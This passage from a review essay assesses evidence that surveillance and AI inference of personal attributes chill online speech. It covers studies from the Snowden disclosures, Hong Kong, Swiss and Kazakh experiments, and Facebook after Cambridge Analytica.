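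*Who's afraid of the NSA?* (Lumley, 2014) called it a wild exaggeration to say that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words, but accepted that there had been a "small but definite change". Lumley, a biostatistician, also noticed that in the early results, searches that might embarrass someone in front of a friend had fallen in much the same way as searches that might interest the government. He concluded that either something other than surveillance was responsible or people were worried about the NSA seeing their searches for porn.

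The 2015 paper partly addresses this. When Marthews and Tucker analysed both ratings together, US searches fell for terms that might cause trouble with the government but not for terms that might cause trouble with a friend. In the other ten countries, searches for both kinds of terms fell. Marthews and Tucker suggest that people there reacted instinctively when they realised their searches weren't private. That is possible, but Lumley's doubt still applies to those countries.

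### Other explanations for the falls

Two bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon on April 15, 2013, and in the same week investigators intercepted letters containing the poison ricin, addressed to President Obama and a senator. Marthews and Tucker's search terms included "ricin" and "pipe bomb". Searches for such terms would probably have surged in April and died down by the summer even without Snowden's disclosures.

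Marthews and Tucker repeated the analysis on 2012 data with a pretend disclosure in June and found no effect, which rules out a yearly pattern but not a one-off event in April 2013. They also controlled for the number of news stories that mentioned the NSA and Snowden, and their estimates changed by less than a thousandth of a point. This control could not have changed the estimates, because the number of stories in a given country and week is the same for every search term and so cannot explain why sensitive terms fell more than others. It also doesn't count stories about terrorism.

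The most useful check used only the five weeks on either side of June 6, so the earlier period began more than two weeks after the Boston bombing. In the US, the fall for government-sensitive terms was 2.0 points for each extra point on the rating scale, close to the 2.2 points for the whole year. This makes the bombing a less likely explanation, although interest in it may not have faded completely by May.

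Penney's study is more exposed to this problem. A surge of interest in April 2013 would fall near the end of his earlier period, tilting that period's trend line upwards and making the drop in June look bigger. His comparison groups only partly help, because a bombing would raise traffic to articles about terrorism much more than to articles about bridges.

*The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers*, an article in Wikipedia's volunteer-produced newspaper, the Signpost, raised another objection. It pointed out that Penney had counted only desktop views at a time when readers were gradually moving to phones. This could explain some of the long decline after June 2013, but it is a poor explanation for a sudden drop, because people didn't all switch to phones in one month and the articles in his comparison groups should have lost desktop readers too. Penney also contrasted the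 falling views of terrorism articles with the growing total for all of Wikipedia, which covered every platform. If the Signpost is right, the two figures don't measure the same thing, and the contrast exaggerates how unusual the terrorism articles were.

People may also have looked up the same things somewhere else. In *Chilling effects and the stock market response to the Snowden revelations*, Rosso, Nasir and Farhadloo (2020) found an abrupt change, from June 2013, in search behaviour on DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users. They interpreted this as a chilling effect, though investors reacted little, judging by the share prices of large cybersecurity companies. If people moved a search from Google to DuckDuckGo because they feared being watched, they were still looking for the answer.

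Marthews and Tucker thought this switching was too small to matter, since DuckDuckGo had only 0.4% of Google's traffic by the end of 2013. But searches for pipe bombs are also a tiny share of Google searches, so they could fall noticeably if a small number of wary users took their riskiest searches elsewhere. Penney likewise could not tell whether his missing readers had found the information on another site.

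### Small, brief or missing effects

Sören Preibusch, whose work Penney summarises, tracked Bing searches and use of Tor, a tool for browsing anonymously, from May 2013 to January 2014. People changed their behaviour straight after the disclosures, but the change faded quickly. Penney's own data suggest a longer effect, but only when the Hamas article is excluded. The data end in August 2014, and he acknowledged that they couldn't show whether the effect lasted. His follow-up, *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, still described significant gaps in the evidence.

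Pacific Standard's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* cites a 2007 survey of Muslim Americans in which 70.7% believed the government was monitoring Muslims' internet activity, but 89.1% said they had not changed what they did online since the attacks of September 11, 2001. This is hard to reconcile with the Brennan Center's conclusion that American Muslims were among the groups that changed their lives substantially because of surveillance. Some respondents may have been reluctant to tell a stranger that they had something to be careful about. Others may have decided that changing their habits would look suspicious, or that they had nothing to hide.

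In *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, a 2017 review of the research, Marthews and Tucker conclude that mass surveillance has a meaningful effect on behaviour. They also explain why many people expected it to have little effect. A driver may panic at the sight of a police car by the road but ignore a programme that collects everybody's data, because the police car suggests that someone is interested in that driver in particular.

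### From reading to speaking

The studies of Wikipedia, Google and DuckDuckGo measured what people read and searched for. None of them recorded what people said they believed. People who avoid an article about dirty bombs are censoring their own questions, which may leave them less informed when they vote, but it doesn't directly change a poll or a town meeting.

These findings are also about observation, because readers feared that an agency would see what they had looked up. Inference is involved only indirectly, through the fear that an official might draw the wrong conclusion from an innocent search. The disclosures did not tell people that a machine could work out their politics from their other writing. The later scandal over Cambridge Analytica, which built profiles of Facebook users for political campaigns, is a closer match.

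Evidence about speech after the Snowden disclosures comes mostly from surveys. In a 2013 survey published in 2014, the Pew Research Center asked American adults whether they would discuss the NSA story in various settings. Of those surveyed, 86% were willing to discuss it in person, but only 42% of Facebook and Twitter users were willing to post about it on those sites. (Penney's article misreports the 86% as the share who were less willing to discuss the story online than offline.) The gap may not come from fear of the NSA, because many people who will discuss politics in person would rather not do so in front of colleagues and former classmates. The survey has no comparable figures from before June 2013, so it cannot show that the disclosures made anyone quieter.

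PEN America, a writers' organisation that campaigns for free expression, reported that 28% of the members it surveyed in 2013 had cut back on or avoided certain online activities because they feared surveillance. That figure may overstate how common this was among writers, since PEN members may be more concerned about surveillance and those who felt strongly may have been more likely to reply. Experiments that randomly choose who is reminded of surveillance can separate the effect of the reminder from other influences, which a survey like this cannot, and several researchers have run them.

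Hong Kong offers better evidence about speech, though the threat there was much more severe. In June 2020 China imposed a national security law on the city that made secession, subversion and collusion with foreign forces punishable by up to life in prison. Wang and Mayer (2023), in *Self-Censorship Under Law*, collected 7 million tweets by Hong Kong users from before and after the law. Because some users delete old tweets, the researchers also used earlier snapshots of Twitter. They compared Hong Kong users with a randomly sampled control group and found clear signs of self-censorship. Hong Kong users also kept talking less about politically sensitive topics as time went on, a more lasting change than Preibusch found after Snowden.

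This result shows how strongly people can react when speech carries an obvious legal risk. It is much weaker evidence of how they react to surveillance alone, because the law threatened prison too. Arrests, emigration and the end of the mass protests of 2019 probably also changed what people wrote about.

A fall in criticism doesn't show how many people still hold critical views. Pro-democracy candidates won a landslide in Hong Kong's district elections in November 2019. Seven months later, while the Chinese government was still considering the national security law, more than 70% of online posts about it were supportive or neutral, according to *After the Dust Settled*. The proportion was similar whether or not a platform let people post anonymously. If fear alone had kept critics quiet, more of them might have spoken up on the anonymous platforms. But critics may not have trusted the anonymity,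 or the law's supporters may have posted more.

Mak, Koo and Rojas (2024), in *Social media engagement against fear of restrictions and surveillance*, surveyed the same Facebook users before the law took effect and shortly afterwards. Users who sided with the pro-democracy or localist camps, which tend to oppose the government, were more afraid of the law. Users who were more afraid tended to manage their privacy more carefully, and those who did so tended to engage more in politics after the law took effect. Mak and colleagues infer that these users were restricting who could see their activity. The study covers only the first months, and its correlations don't prove that fear changed users' behaviour.

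If the interpretation is right, some of the government's opponents kept talking, but to a smaller audience, and anyone who judged opinion in Hong Kong from public posts would have missed them.

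## Does awareness of monitoring cause silence in controlled experiments?

Wikipedia's articles on terrorism lost readers in June 2013, but surveillance was only one of several possible reasons. An experiment can rule out the others. A researcher randomly assigns some participants to read a reminder that someone is monitoring them, then asks everyone the same questions. Random assignment distributes roughly evenly across the groups any shy people, political activists and people who have just seen alarming news. If the groups' answers differ by more than luck would explain, the reminder must have caused the difference.

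However, researchers can randomise only who is reminded of surveillance. People who aren't reminded still carry phones, accept cookies and know that intelligence agencies exist. An experiment therefore measures the effect of thinking about surveillance more than usual, which may be a small part of surveillance's total effect on people. The reminders are also mainly about being observed, rather than about having one's beliefs inferred.

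### Early experiments with mixed results

Elizabeth Stoycheff, a communication researcher, ran one of the first experiments of this kind in January 2015 and published it in 2016. She recruited 255 American adults through a survey firm and randomly assigned 121 of them to read, three times, that the NSA monitors what citizens do online and that the researchers could not prevent this. All the participants then saw an invented Facebook post about US air strikes on the Islamic State and rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to comment on it, share it, like it or write a post on the same subject.

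The reminder made no detectable difference by itself, even to people who thought most Americans disagreed with them about the air strikes. Stoycheff found an effect only after adding a third factor, whether people considered government monitoring justified. Later papers sometimes leave out that condition. For example, *The Role of Digital Communication Needs and Norms for Dataveillance-Related Self-Inhibition* (Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that people who perceive surveillance hold back when opinion seems to be against them. The original finding is fragile because it depends on three factors at once, so it rests on small subgroups of the 255 people. Stoycheff also asked whether monitoring was justified after showing the reminder, so the reminder could have changed people's answers.

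*Cookies and content moderation* (Stoycheff, 2023) tested a subtler reminder of monitoring on 540 Americans. Some participants read a website's privacy policy that mentioned cookies, the small files that let sites recognise returning visitors. Others read one that mentioned content moderation, the possible removal of posts by the site. Both policies provoked negative feelings, but only the cookie policy had a chilling effect on political activity. Adding a national security justification partly reduced participants' fear but not the chilling effect, so fear probably doesn't fully explain it.

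*Chilling Effects as a Result of Corporate Surveillance in Digital Communication* (Strycharz and Segijn, 2024) compared American and Dutch media users. A related study by the same researchers, which included an experiment with 536 people, varied how advertisers collected data. The size of the chilling effect depended on the collection method, and chilling effects were more common in the United States. Stricter European privacy law might explain that difference, but the two countries differ in many other ways.

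Stubenvoll and Binder (2024), in *Is knowledge power?*, tested whether teaching people about data collection would frighten them into silence. Among 500 students in Austria, most of them women, some learned facts about data collection and others learned practical skills for dealing with it. Neither lesson significantly changed what the students did, and those who learned the facts experienced less chilling over time. Knowing what companies collect may replace a vague worry with a more limited one. If so, teaching the public about surveillance need not silence people, though a lesson is much less threatening than a message that the NSA is monitoring you.

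### Six weeks of news stories in Switzerland

Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough experiment in a democracy, reported in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*. They recruited German-speaking Swiss internet users from a panel run by the polling company YouGov and told them the study was about reading news online. Each participant received 19 prompts over six weeks in September and October 2023. Each prompt consisted of a notification, a short news article on a sensitive subject, such as online dating or health apps, and then questions.

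Each article came in two versions. For example, one version covered a new abortion ban in some US states, and the other covered women who were deleting their period-tracking apps because they worried about how their data might be used in connection with the ban. At every prompt, each person had a 70% chance of seeing the version about dataveillance and a 30% chance of seeing the ordinary version. The period-tracking story comes close to attribute inference, since anyone using such data to look for abortions would have to infer them.

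The researchers analysed the 827 people who completed at least 12 prompts, and mainly compared each person's ratings with their own other ratings. Suppose a shy woman rates her comfort with sharing opinions at 2 after the dataveillance stories and 3 after the ordinary ones. Her shyness lowers both ratings equally, so it can't explain the gap. This comparison can detect effects that large differences between people would otherwise hide.

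After each article, the team measured three things:

- **Sharing opinions.** Participants rated from 1 to 5 how comfortable they would feel giving their opinion on the subject on an online service they liked to use.
- **Searching.** They could say that they weren't comfortable searching for sensitive information on the subject, or do the search and paste in a link.
- **Disclosing.** For some subjects, they answered a personal question, such as whether they had been vaccinated against COVID, or said they weren't comfortable answering it online.

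Comfort with sharing opinions was 0.17 points lower after the dataveillance stories, equivalent to about one person in six moving down one point on the scale. The other two results are given in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds of being comfortable searching fell to 0.87 times their level without exposure, and the odds of being comfortable disclosing fell to 0.77 times. For someone with a 60% chance of being comfortable, that chance would fall to about 57% for searching and 54% for disclosing. For someone starting at 95%, the larger effect would lower the chance to about 94%.

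These effects are small compared with differences between people. Women, for example, were 0.36 points less comfortable sharing opinions than men were, about twice the effect of a dataveillance story. Festic and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the stories affected people differently by gender, age or education.

However, the model's estimates for individuals' opinion sharing ranged from a fall of about 0.50 to a rise of 0.17, so the stories may have made a few people bolder. The team calls this a "warming effect" and suggests it comes from reactance, the urge to reassert a freedom that seems threatened. White and Zimbardo raised the same possibility in 1975, in what was probably the first paper to name the chilling effect of surveillance. They also proposed that surveillance makes people feel singled out, and that people in a threatening setting try to blend in.

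The stories hardly changed how watched people felt. Participants rated statements such as "My every move is watched online" from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.77 after the dataveillance stories and 3.69 after the ordinary ones. The estimated gap was only 0.04 after adjusting for time and differences between people. In raw points, comfort with sharing opinions fell at least twice as much as the sense of being watched rose. The statements may be too imprecise to detect small changes in a feeling that was already strong. The two versions also told different stories, and someone might be less comfortable commenting on period-tracking apps than on an abortion ban for reasons unrelated to surveillance. Random assignment shows that the stories caused the discomfort, but not which part of them did.

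People who happened to receive more of the dataveillance stories over the six weeks were less comfortable searching than people who received fewer, but not significantly less comfortable sharing opinions or disclosing information. This is a weak test because each prompt had a 70% chance of including a story, so most people received a similar total of around 13. For sharing opinions, constant exposure is estimated to lower comfort by 0.42 points compared with no exposure, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of about 0.9 to a rise of about 0.1. The data are compatible with no lasting effect and with one several times larger than the momentary effect.

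The team later held focus groups with 33 participants. Most had not noticed that the articles came in two kinds, so they were probably not giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Several said they trusted the university and so held back less in the study than in everyday life. The researchers conclude that the experiment probably understates chilling effects. That is plausible, but by the time of the focus groups the participants knew what the study was about and had seen their own results.

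### A reminder of government surveillance in Kazakhstan

*Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) reports a larger experiment in Kazakhstan, where people have more to fear. The country requires people to register SIM cards with an identity document. In 2019 the government made users install a certificate that could decrypt their internet traffic, though it was active for only about three weeks. In January 2022 security forces put down mass protests, with thousands of arrests and hundreds of deaths.

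In November 2023, Karpa recruited respondents through social media advertisements and randomly divided them into three groups. One group read only a standard instruction, another read that the government might be able to access information about their online activity, and the third read that encryption would keep their answers confidential. Karpa then asked everyone whether each of four things was justified, with "prefer not to answer" as an option: taking part in protests for political change, helping Russia avoid Western sanctions, Russia's war in Ukraine, and working more than 50 hours a week. The question about working hours was a placebo, because people have little reason to fear answering it.

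The final sample was 5,025 people out of 28,201 who had started the survey. Most of the others left in the first few pages, and only 25 left after reading their assigned text, so dropping out can't explain differences between the groups. But the results describe only people who were willing to finish a political survey in Kazakhstan.

About 30% of the control group refused each of the sensitive questions. Some of them may have had no opinion, since the survey had no "don't know" option, but chance would have put about as many undecided people in every group. The surveillance reminder raised refusals on the sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points on average and did not affect answers to the placebo question. Karpa found the clearest effect on the question about protest, where refusals rose by 4.2 points. Refusals on the other two rose by 2.5 to 3.1 points, which chance could more easily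 explain.

Karpa concludes that the protest question drove the overall effect. That fits the recent history, but the three estimates are close together, and the reminder may have affected all three questions about equally. The overall estimate is also less certain than its standard error suggests. That standard error is about what one would get if the 15,075 answers came from 15,075 different people, but each respondent gave three. The effect would probably remain after correcting for this, with a wider margin of error.

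The reminder raised refusals by 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and by only 0.9 among everyone else. Foreign media here included Russian, Turkish and Chinese outlets as well as Western ones, so following them doesn't make someone a dissident. In general, people who followed them were about 12 points less likely than others to refuse a sensitive question. Karpa's explanation is that they know better which questions are dangerous, and the reminder prompts them to act on that knowledge. Alternatively, many of the others may already have been keeping quiet, so the reminder had little effect on them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

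The promise of encryption changed refusals by 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Karpa suggests that people feel a loss of privacy more strongly than a gain, or that the message was too similar to the standard instruction for respondents to notice a difference. Respondents may also not have believed the promise, because the survey paid them about $1.50 through their phone numbers, which in Kazakhstan can be traced to a name.

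### Comparing the sizes

| Experiment | Participants | What varied | Result compared with the control condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stoycheff's 2016 experiment | 255, US | Reminder of NSA monitoring | No overall effect on willingness to speak |
| Stoycheff (2023) | 540, US | Privacy policy mentioning cookies or moderation | Only the cookie policy chilled political activity |
| Strycharz and Segijn | 536, US and Netherlands | How advertisers collect data | Chilling depended on the method and was more common in the US |
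| Stubenvoll and Binder | 500, Austria | Lessons on data collection | No significant effect on behaviour |
| Festic and colleagues, opinions | 827, Switzerland | News stories about dataveillance | Comfort down 0.17 on a five-point scale |
| Festic and colleagues, searching | Same | Same | Odds of comfort 0.87 times as high |
| Festic and colleagues, disclosing | Same | Same | Odds of comfort 0.77 times as high |
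| Karpa, surveillance | 5,025, Kazakhstan | Reminder of government access | Refusals up 3.3 points |
| Karpa, privacy | Same | Promise of encryption | Refusals up 0.3 points, not significant |

The usual conversions allow a rough comparison in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. The three Swiss effects and the effect of the Kazakh surveillance reminder are all between about 0.05 and 0.15. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 a small effect, and Daoust-Braun and colleagues also say that effects in this field tend to be small.

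Experiments on chilling effects are hard to compare partly because researchers have measured the effects in different ways. *Development and validation of the chilling effects in media scale* (2026) presents a common questionnaire, with separate versions for corporate and government surveillance because people's reactions to the two only partly overlapped. A study of advertising may therefore be a poor guide to how people react to police surveillance.

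### Discomfort and actual silence

Most of these experiments measured something other than speech. Nobody actually commented on Stoycheff's invented Facebook post, and Festic and colleagues asked people how comfortable they would feel sharing an opinion but did not observe whether they shared it. Festic and colleagues' other two measures are closer to behaviour, because participants had to carry out a search or answer a personal question. Karpa measured behaviour by recording whether each respondent answered the question.

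People lose nothing by refusing a survey question, however, while someone who stops posting about politics may lose touch with friends or miss the debate. People might therefore be more willing to skip a question than to give up a habit they value. Daoust-Braun and colleagues tested a version of this idea in a survey of 898 Swiss internet users. People who noticed dataveillance more and expected worse consequences from it reported holding back more. That link was no weaker among people who felt a strong need to communicate online or thought others expected them to. But the survey relied on self-reports collected at one time, so it can't establish cause and effect.

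Evidence from outside the experiments suggests that worry about privacy slightly affects behaviour. *A Longitudinal Analysis of the Privacy Paradox* followed 1,403 people in Germany through three interviews, six months apart. When people were more concerned about privacy than usual, they shared slightly less information than usual. The researchers found no long-term effect of concern on sharing.

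Hermstrüwer and Dickert (2017) found a more worrying result in *Sharing is Daring*, which studied choices about real data. People tended to stick with a default that kept their data, even when deleting it cost little. They concluded that prominent consent options can push people towards social conformity, which privacy law is meant to curb. This fits Stoycheff's finding about the cookie policy. In a Swiss pretest with 2,974 people, though, a notification about data use had no significant effect on how watched people felt unless a news article accompanied it.

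The small effects in experiments contrast with what people report about themselves. Daoust-Braun and colleagues cite a 2025 report in which a majority of Swiss internet users said they held back online at least occasionally. Some of that may be exaggeration. But even after the ordinary stories, the Swiss participants rated their sense of being watched well above the midpoint of the scale, so many may have adjusted their habits years earlier. Measuring that would require a control group of people who had never lived with dataveillance, which researchers cannot recruit.

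This also makes it hard to compare democracies with autocracies. The effects in Kazakhstan and Switzerland are similar in size, although a wrong answer is much more dangerous in Kazakhstan. This may be because most Kazakhs already knew about government surveillance, so the reminder added little. Surveillance may already have silenced many of the 30% who refused sensitive questions without any reminder, but the experiment can't measure how many. The surveillance system itself could therefore have a large effect even though an extra reminder has a small one.

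### Fading or building up

Karpa's respondents answered right after reading the reminder, and the Swiss participants answered right after reading each article. These experiments therefore measure reactions over minutes, but silence would have to last for months to distort an election or policy. Büchi and colleagues expect that communication never quite recovers from a scare. If they are right, repeated scares would gradually reduce it.

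*Temporal Dynamics of Chilling Effects of Dataveillance* (Odermatt, Kappeler and colleagues, 2024) examined how these effects changed over time in the Swiss data. Participants' average sense of being watched rose from 3.53 at the first prompt to 3.80 at the last. They became slightly less comfortable disclosing personal information, which the researchers see as a sign that chilling effects accumulate. But they became more comfortable sharing opinions (the average rose from 2.45 to 2.88), and the researchers suggest that people recover quickly from chilling effects on opinion sharing.

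Neither trend is strong evidence, because the study had no group that read only ordinary stories for six weeks. People may have become more comfortable sharing opinions because they had got used to the questions. If the effects of one story lingered until the next prompt, the main result would be too small. Each prompt had a 70% chance of showing a dataveillance story, so most people who read an ordinary story had recently read a dataveillance one, and any leftover unease would have lowered the comparison rating.

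### Results that may be missing

Journals tend to prefer positive findings, and this bias matters most when the true effect is small. Suppose a reminder of surveillance really raises refusals from 30% to 33%, and many researchers each test it on 255 people. A difference would have to be about 11 points to be statistically significant. If only the significant results were published, readers would see estimates more than three times too large and conclude that surveillance silences far more people than it does.

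Journals have published some null results, including those for Stubenvoll and Binder's lessons and Karpa's privacy message. The experiments are too few, and their measures too varied, to estimate how many other null results went unpublished. The best protection against this problem is to publish the plan before collecting the data, as both Festic and colleagues and Karpa did. These two studies also had the largest samples, and they found small effects.

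Researchers still make some decisions after publishing a plan. Karpa departed from his plan in some respects, which he discusses in a supplement. Festic and colleagues dropped two of their 19 topics, online grooming and household electricity use, because the dataveillance stories about them had not made people feel more watched. That is reasonable for testing whether feeling watched leads to silence, but it leaves out two cases where news about data collection did not increase that feeling.

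## Does being inferred, rather than being watched, change what people say?

The Swiss and Kazakh experiments reminded people that someone might see what they did online. Silence protects people much less from attribute inference than from observation, so those who expect a machine to guess their views may behave differently from those who feel watched. Three conflicting predictions about how people who expect inference will behave are plausible.

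Inference may make people cautious about more topics than watching does. If the owner of the coal plant can only watch, the nurse who privately wants it closed just has to keep quiet about the plant. If he can buy an estimate of every resident's view, she also has to think about whether following an environmental charity, posting on an asthma forum or buying the electric car she wants could reveal hers. She might withdraw from discussions that have nothing to do with the plant.

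People may instead hide their views less. If the owner will probably work out her view whatever she does, silence gives her little protection and denies her the satisfaction of being honest, so she may as well speak.

Or nothing may change, because people are unaware of the inferences or feel unable to prevent them.

### When hiding stops paying

A little arithmetic makes the case for less concealment precise. The benefit of hiding a belief is the punishment it can be expected to avoid:

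gain from hiding = penalty × (chance of being identified if she speaks − chance of being identified if she hides)

These numbers are made up for illustration. Suppose the penalty is 10 units, and the owner has a 0.95 chance of identifying the nurse as a supporter of closure if she speaks at the meeting and a 0.05 chance if she doesn't. Staying silent reduces her expected penalty by 10 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 9 units. If attribute inference raises the owner's chance of identifying her when she is silent to 0.80, staying silent reduces her expected penalty by only 10 × (0.95 − 0.80) = 1.5 units.

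Her choice then depends on how much she values honesty. If honesty is worth 3 to her, she stays quiet when hiding lowers her expected punishment by 9, and speaks when it lowers it by only 1.5. The town then hears her real opinion, but she is much worse off, because her expected punishment used to be 0.5 if she hid and is now 8 if she hides and 9.5 if she speaks. So a rise in candour wouldn't necessarily mean that people felt freer.

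A chance of 0.80 is a high estimate of what the technology can do. The more cautious estimates from Lee and colleagues suggest about 0.7 for a committed partisan who has posted a lot, which would make hiding worth 2.5. For someone who has written only a few posts, hiding would be worth nearly as much as before. In either case, her decision depends on the chance she believes in, whether or not it is accurate.

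The formula also assumes that the owner punishes a guess as harshly as a statement. But an employer can defend a dismissal, or a government a deportation, more easily with a quotation than with a model's score. If the nurse would lose 10 for saying it and 2 for being suspected of thinking it, hiding would be worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.80 × 2 = 7.9, and she would stay quiet even though the owner was fairly sure what she thought.

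She could also remove some of the traces that identify her. If unfollowing the charity and leaving the asthma forum reduced the owner's chance of identifying her from 0.80 to 0.30, hiding would be worth 6.5. That would still be better than honesty unless removing the traces took more than 3.5 off her payoff.

| Situation | Chance if she speaks | Chance if she hides | What hiding is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
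| The owner can only watch | 0.95 | 0.05 | 9 |
| The owner can infer her view | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.5 |
| He can infer it, but a guess costs her only 2 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 7.9 |
| He can infer it, and she cleans up her traces | 0.95 | 0.30 | 6.5, minus the cost of the clean-up |

Inference therefore makes people speak up only if punishers will act on a guess and people can do little to prevent that guess. Researchers have tested how well people can prevent such guesses.

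### Finding and removing the clues

In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 American adults short online comments written by a language model. (PII stands for personally identifiable information, such as names and phone numbers.) Each comment gave away one of eight attributes, none of them a political or religious belief: age, sex, education, income, occupation, relationship status, location or place of birth.

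For each of four comments, participants first rated how likely it was that an LLM could infer each of the eight attributes. The researchers then revealed the right answer, asked how concerned they would be about including the text in a chatbot conversation, and had them rewrite it to block the inference without changing its meaning.

Participants spotted the attribute a text revealed 67% of the time when it was location, but only 21% when it was occupation. On average they spotted it 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. Only 8% got all four right, and 14% got none. Participants also sometimes thought a text revealed an attribute when it didn't, as 57% did for one pairing of text and attribute.

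A second score gave credit for ruling out the other seven attributes as well. Participants averaged 0.58, which Wang and colleagues compare with 0.4 for random answers. This comparison overstates how well they did, because answering "unlikely" every time would have scored 0.5.

These results cast doubt on the idea that people will remove whatever gives them away. If the nurse is no better at this than the participants were, she may delete harmless posts and leave the revealing ones, so caution would spread without protecting her.

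Only 28% of participants' rewrites stopped a model from inferring the attribute, compared with 50% of the rewrites that ChatGPT produced from a simple prompt. One comment said the writer's MBA had helped their career and personal life. A participant who changed "MBA" to "my degree" succeeded, but another removed the reference to a career and kept "MBA", so the model could still infer the writer's level of education. Someone trying to hide that a writer was a taxi driver changed "driving them around" to "gave them rides", which didn't help.

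Most people paraphrased, which was the least effective strategy. It worked in 37% of the paraphrased texts that the researchers analysed in detail, compared with 67% for replacing a specific detail with a general one and 71% for making the text more ambiguous. These percentages overstate the overall success rate of the rewrites, because the researchers tried to pick equal numbers of successes and failures for this analysis, so they are useful only for comparing the strategies.

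In real life the task is harder in one way, because nobody tells people which attribute a model has inferred from which post. But participants were protecting an imaginary stranger, and might have tried harder to protect their own secrets.

Participants also differed in how much they cared, with 44% at least slightly concerned about all four comments and 28% not concerned about any. They answered after a practice round had made clear that the study was about privacy. If more than a quarter of people aren't concerned about inferences that a researcher has just pointed out to them, inferences they never see probably won't change what many people post.

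### Reactions to seeing the guesses

In *The Neighborhood*, presented at a 2026 conference, Yu, Símon and Wilson describe a simulated social network they built to teach people what AI can infer. The 262 participants thought they were trying out a new platform. For at least five minutes they wrote posts, followed accounts and liked messages, while a language model played the other users. The researchers then explained that AI could infer personal traits from this activity and offered each person a report about themselves, which 218 accepted.

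OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the reports, guessing each person's age, gender, region and personality. It was right about gender 78% of the time and about age 43% of the time. People who had done nothing beyond creating an account rated its guesses about as accurate as random ones. Ratings rose only very slightly with activity, so cutting back a little would give little protection. Some participants said they were "freaked out" by correct guesses, while others were impressed or even glad. A few attributed the model's mistakes to false details they had deliberately put in their profiles before learning about the profiling.

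At the end, 56.7% said they expected to think more carefully about what they did online. Of the figures in these studies, this comes closest to showing that awareness of inference changes behaviour, but it is weak evidence. Thinking more carefully might mean avoiding political topics, or it might mean removing a home town from a profile. The study had no comparison group that used the platform without learning about profiling. Participants had also just seen a demonstration designed to worry them, so they could easily have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that only a follow-up could show whether anyone's behaviour changed.

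*The Neighborhood* showed people what a model could learn from a few minutes on a strange website. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* used much more personal data. The study had 18 regular ChatGPT users upload their own chat histories, then used a purpose-built tool to list what a model could infer from them. Participants chose half of the inferences they rated, and the tool picked the other half from those it ranked as most sensitive. Participants rated 77% of the 215 inferences as accurate.

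Participants mostly reacted with curiosity. Their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. One described a conclusion about legal records and gender identity as a bit of a violation in the current political climate. Participants were uncomfortable with 22 inaccurate inferences and 15 accurate ones.

Among the inferences that people found intrusive, the 23 that also surprised them had an average comfort rating of 1.74, compared with 3.17 for the 12 that did not. If surprise caused the difference, unease about inference might fade as people come to expect it, which would favour the prediction that little changes. But the comparison covers only 35 inferences, and the unsurprising ones may simply have been milder.

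Comfort also depended on who would use the information. Participants rated their comfort at 3.75 with the AI platform using an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 with advertisers using it and 2.34 with outside apps using it to act on their behalf. The researchers didn't ask about employers, parents or the police, but given the drop from the AI platform to advertisers, those ratings might have been much lower. The sample probably also skews toward people who are more comfortable, since those who worry a lot about inference are unlikely to volunteer years of private conversations.

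### Editing, withdrawing and imagining

*Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (Krsek, Ritter and colleagues, 2026) examined what people might do if a tool warned them before they posted. The tool would estimate how many people a draft could describe. For example, "a woman in the United States" fits about 170 million people, and adding that she plays tennis reduces the number to about 11 million.

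The researchers showed 44 Reddit users unfinished comic strips about characters who want to post anonymously and fear exposure. In one, a woman wants advice about an ex who is harassing her. In each strip, the character runs the draft through the tool, and the participant writes what happens next. Each participant completed three strips, for a total of 132 stories.

In 87 of the stories, the character edited the post to reduce the risk. In 25, the character withdrew by not posting, deleting posts or leaving Reddit. Withdrawal was most common in stories where the character felt overwhelmed by the warning and didn't know how to fix the draft. One participant wrote about a man called Gray, who had drafted a political post and wondered whether it was worth the risk to himself and his family.

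These are predictions about fictional people, and the strips had already described the characters as frightened. Every version also included a risk estimate, so nobody knows how many characters would have edited or abandoned their posts without one. The nurse also faces a different threat, because her name is known and she hides her belief, whereas an anonymous poster states a belief openly and hides their name.

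The stories still suggest what people might lose by being cautious. One participant imagined a woman who removed the identifying details and got only generic advice. If people respond to inference by making their posts vaguer, the posts might become less useful to everyone else even if their number hardly changes, and a study that only counted posts would miss this. Estimates of how many people a post fits can also mislead. One participant read an estimate of 20 as a reassuring one-in-20 chance of identification.

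Across these four studies, the only thing participants actually did in response to learning about inference was rewrite a stranger's comment. The other evidence is expectation, feeling or fiction, and there is reason to discount it, since worry about privacy had only a slight effect on sharing in the German study described earlier.

### Facebook after Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz and used it to profile voters. The public learned from the scandal that a campaign might work out their personality and politics from their likes.

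Likes, shares and posts on Facebook fell by almost 20% after April 2018, according to Mixpanel analytics data reported in The Guardian's *Facebook Usage Falling After Privacy Scandals, Data Suggests*. They dropped by more than 10% within a month, recovered a little over the summer, and fell again in the autumn and winter, apart from a brief rally around the US midterm elections. But Facebook's own figures showed that daily and monthly users rose in the year to March 2019.

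Both sets of figures can be right, because someone who logs on and scrolls without pressing anything still counts as a user. If the number of users rose by 5% while actions fell by 20%, actions per user would have fallen by about 24%. This looks like what would happen if more people became cautious and stayed on the site but left fewer traces to analyse.

The timing only weakly supports that reading. The first drop came soon after the story broke, but Mixpanel's baseline, April 2018, was the first full month after it, so the figures can't show whether people pulled back when they heard the news. If many did so in March, the baseline is too low and the comparison misses them. The later fall, in the autumn and winter, came when Facebook had other troubles. In September it discovered a breach affecting 50 million accounts, and in November it admitted hiring a public relations firm to attack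 the philanthropist George Soros.

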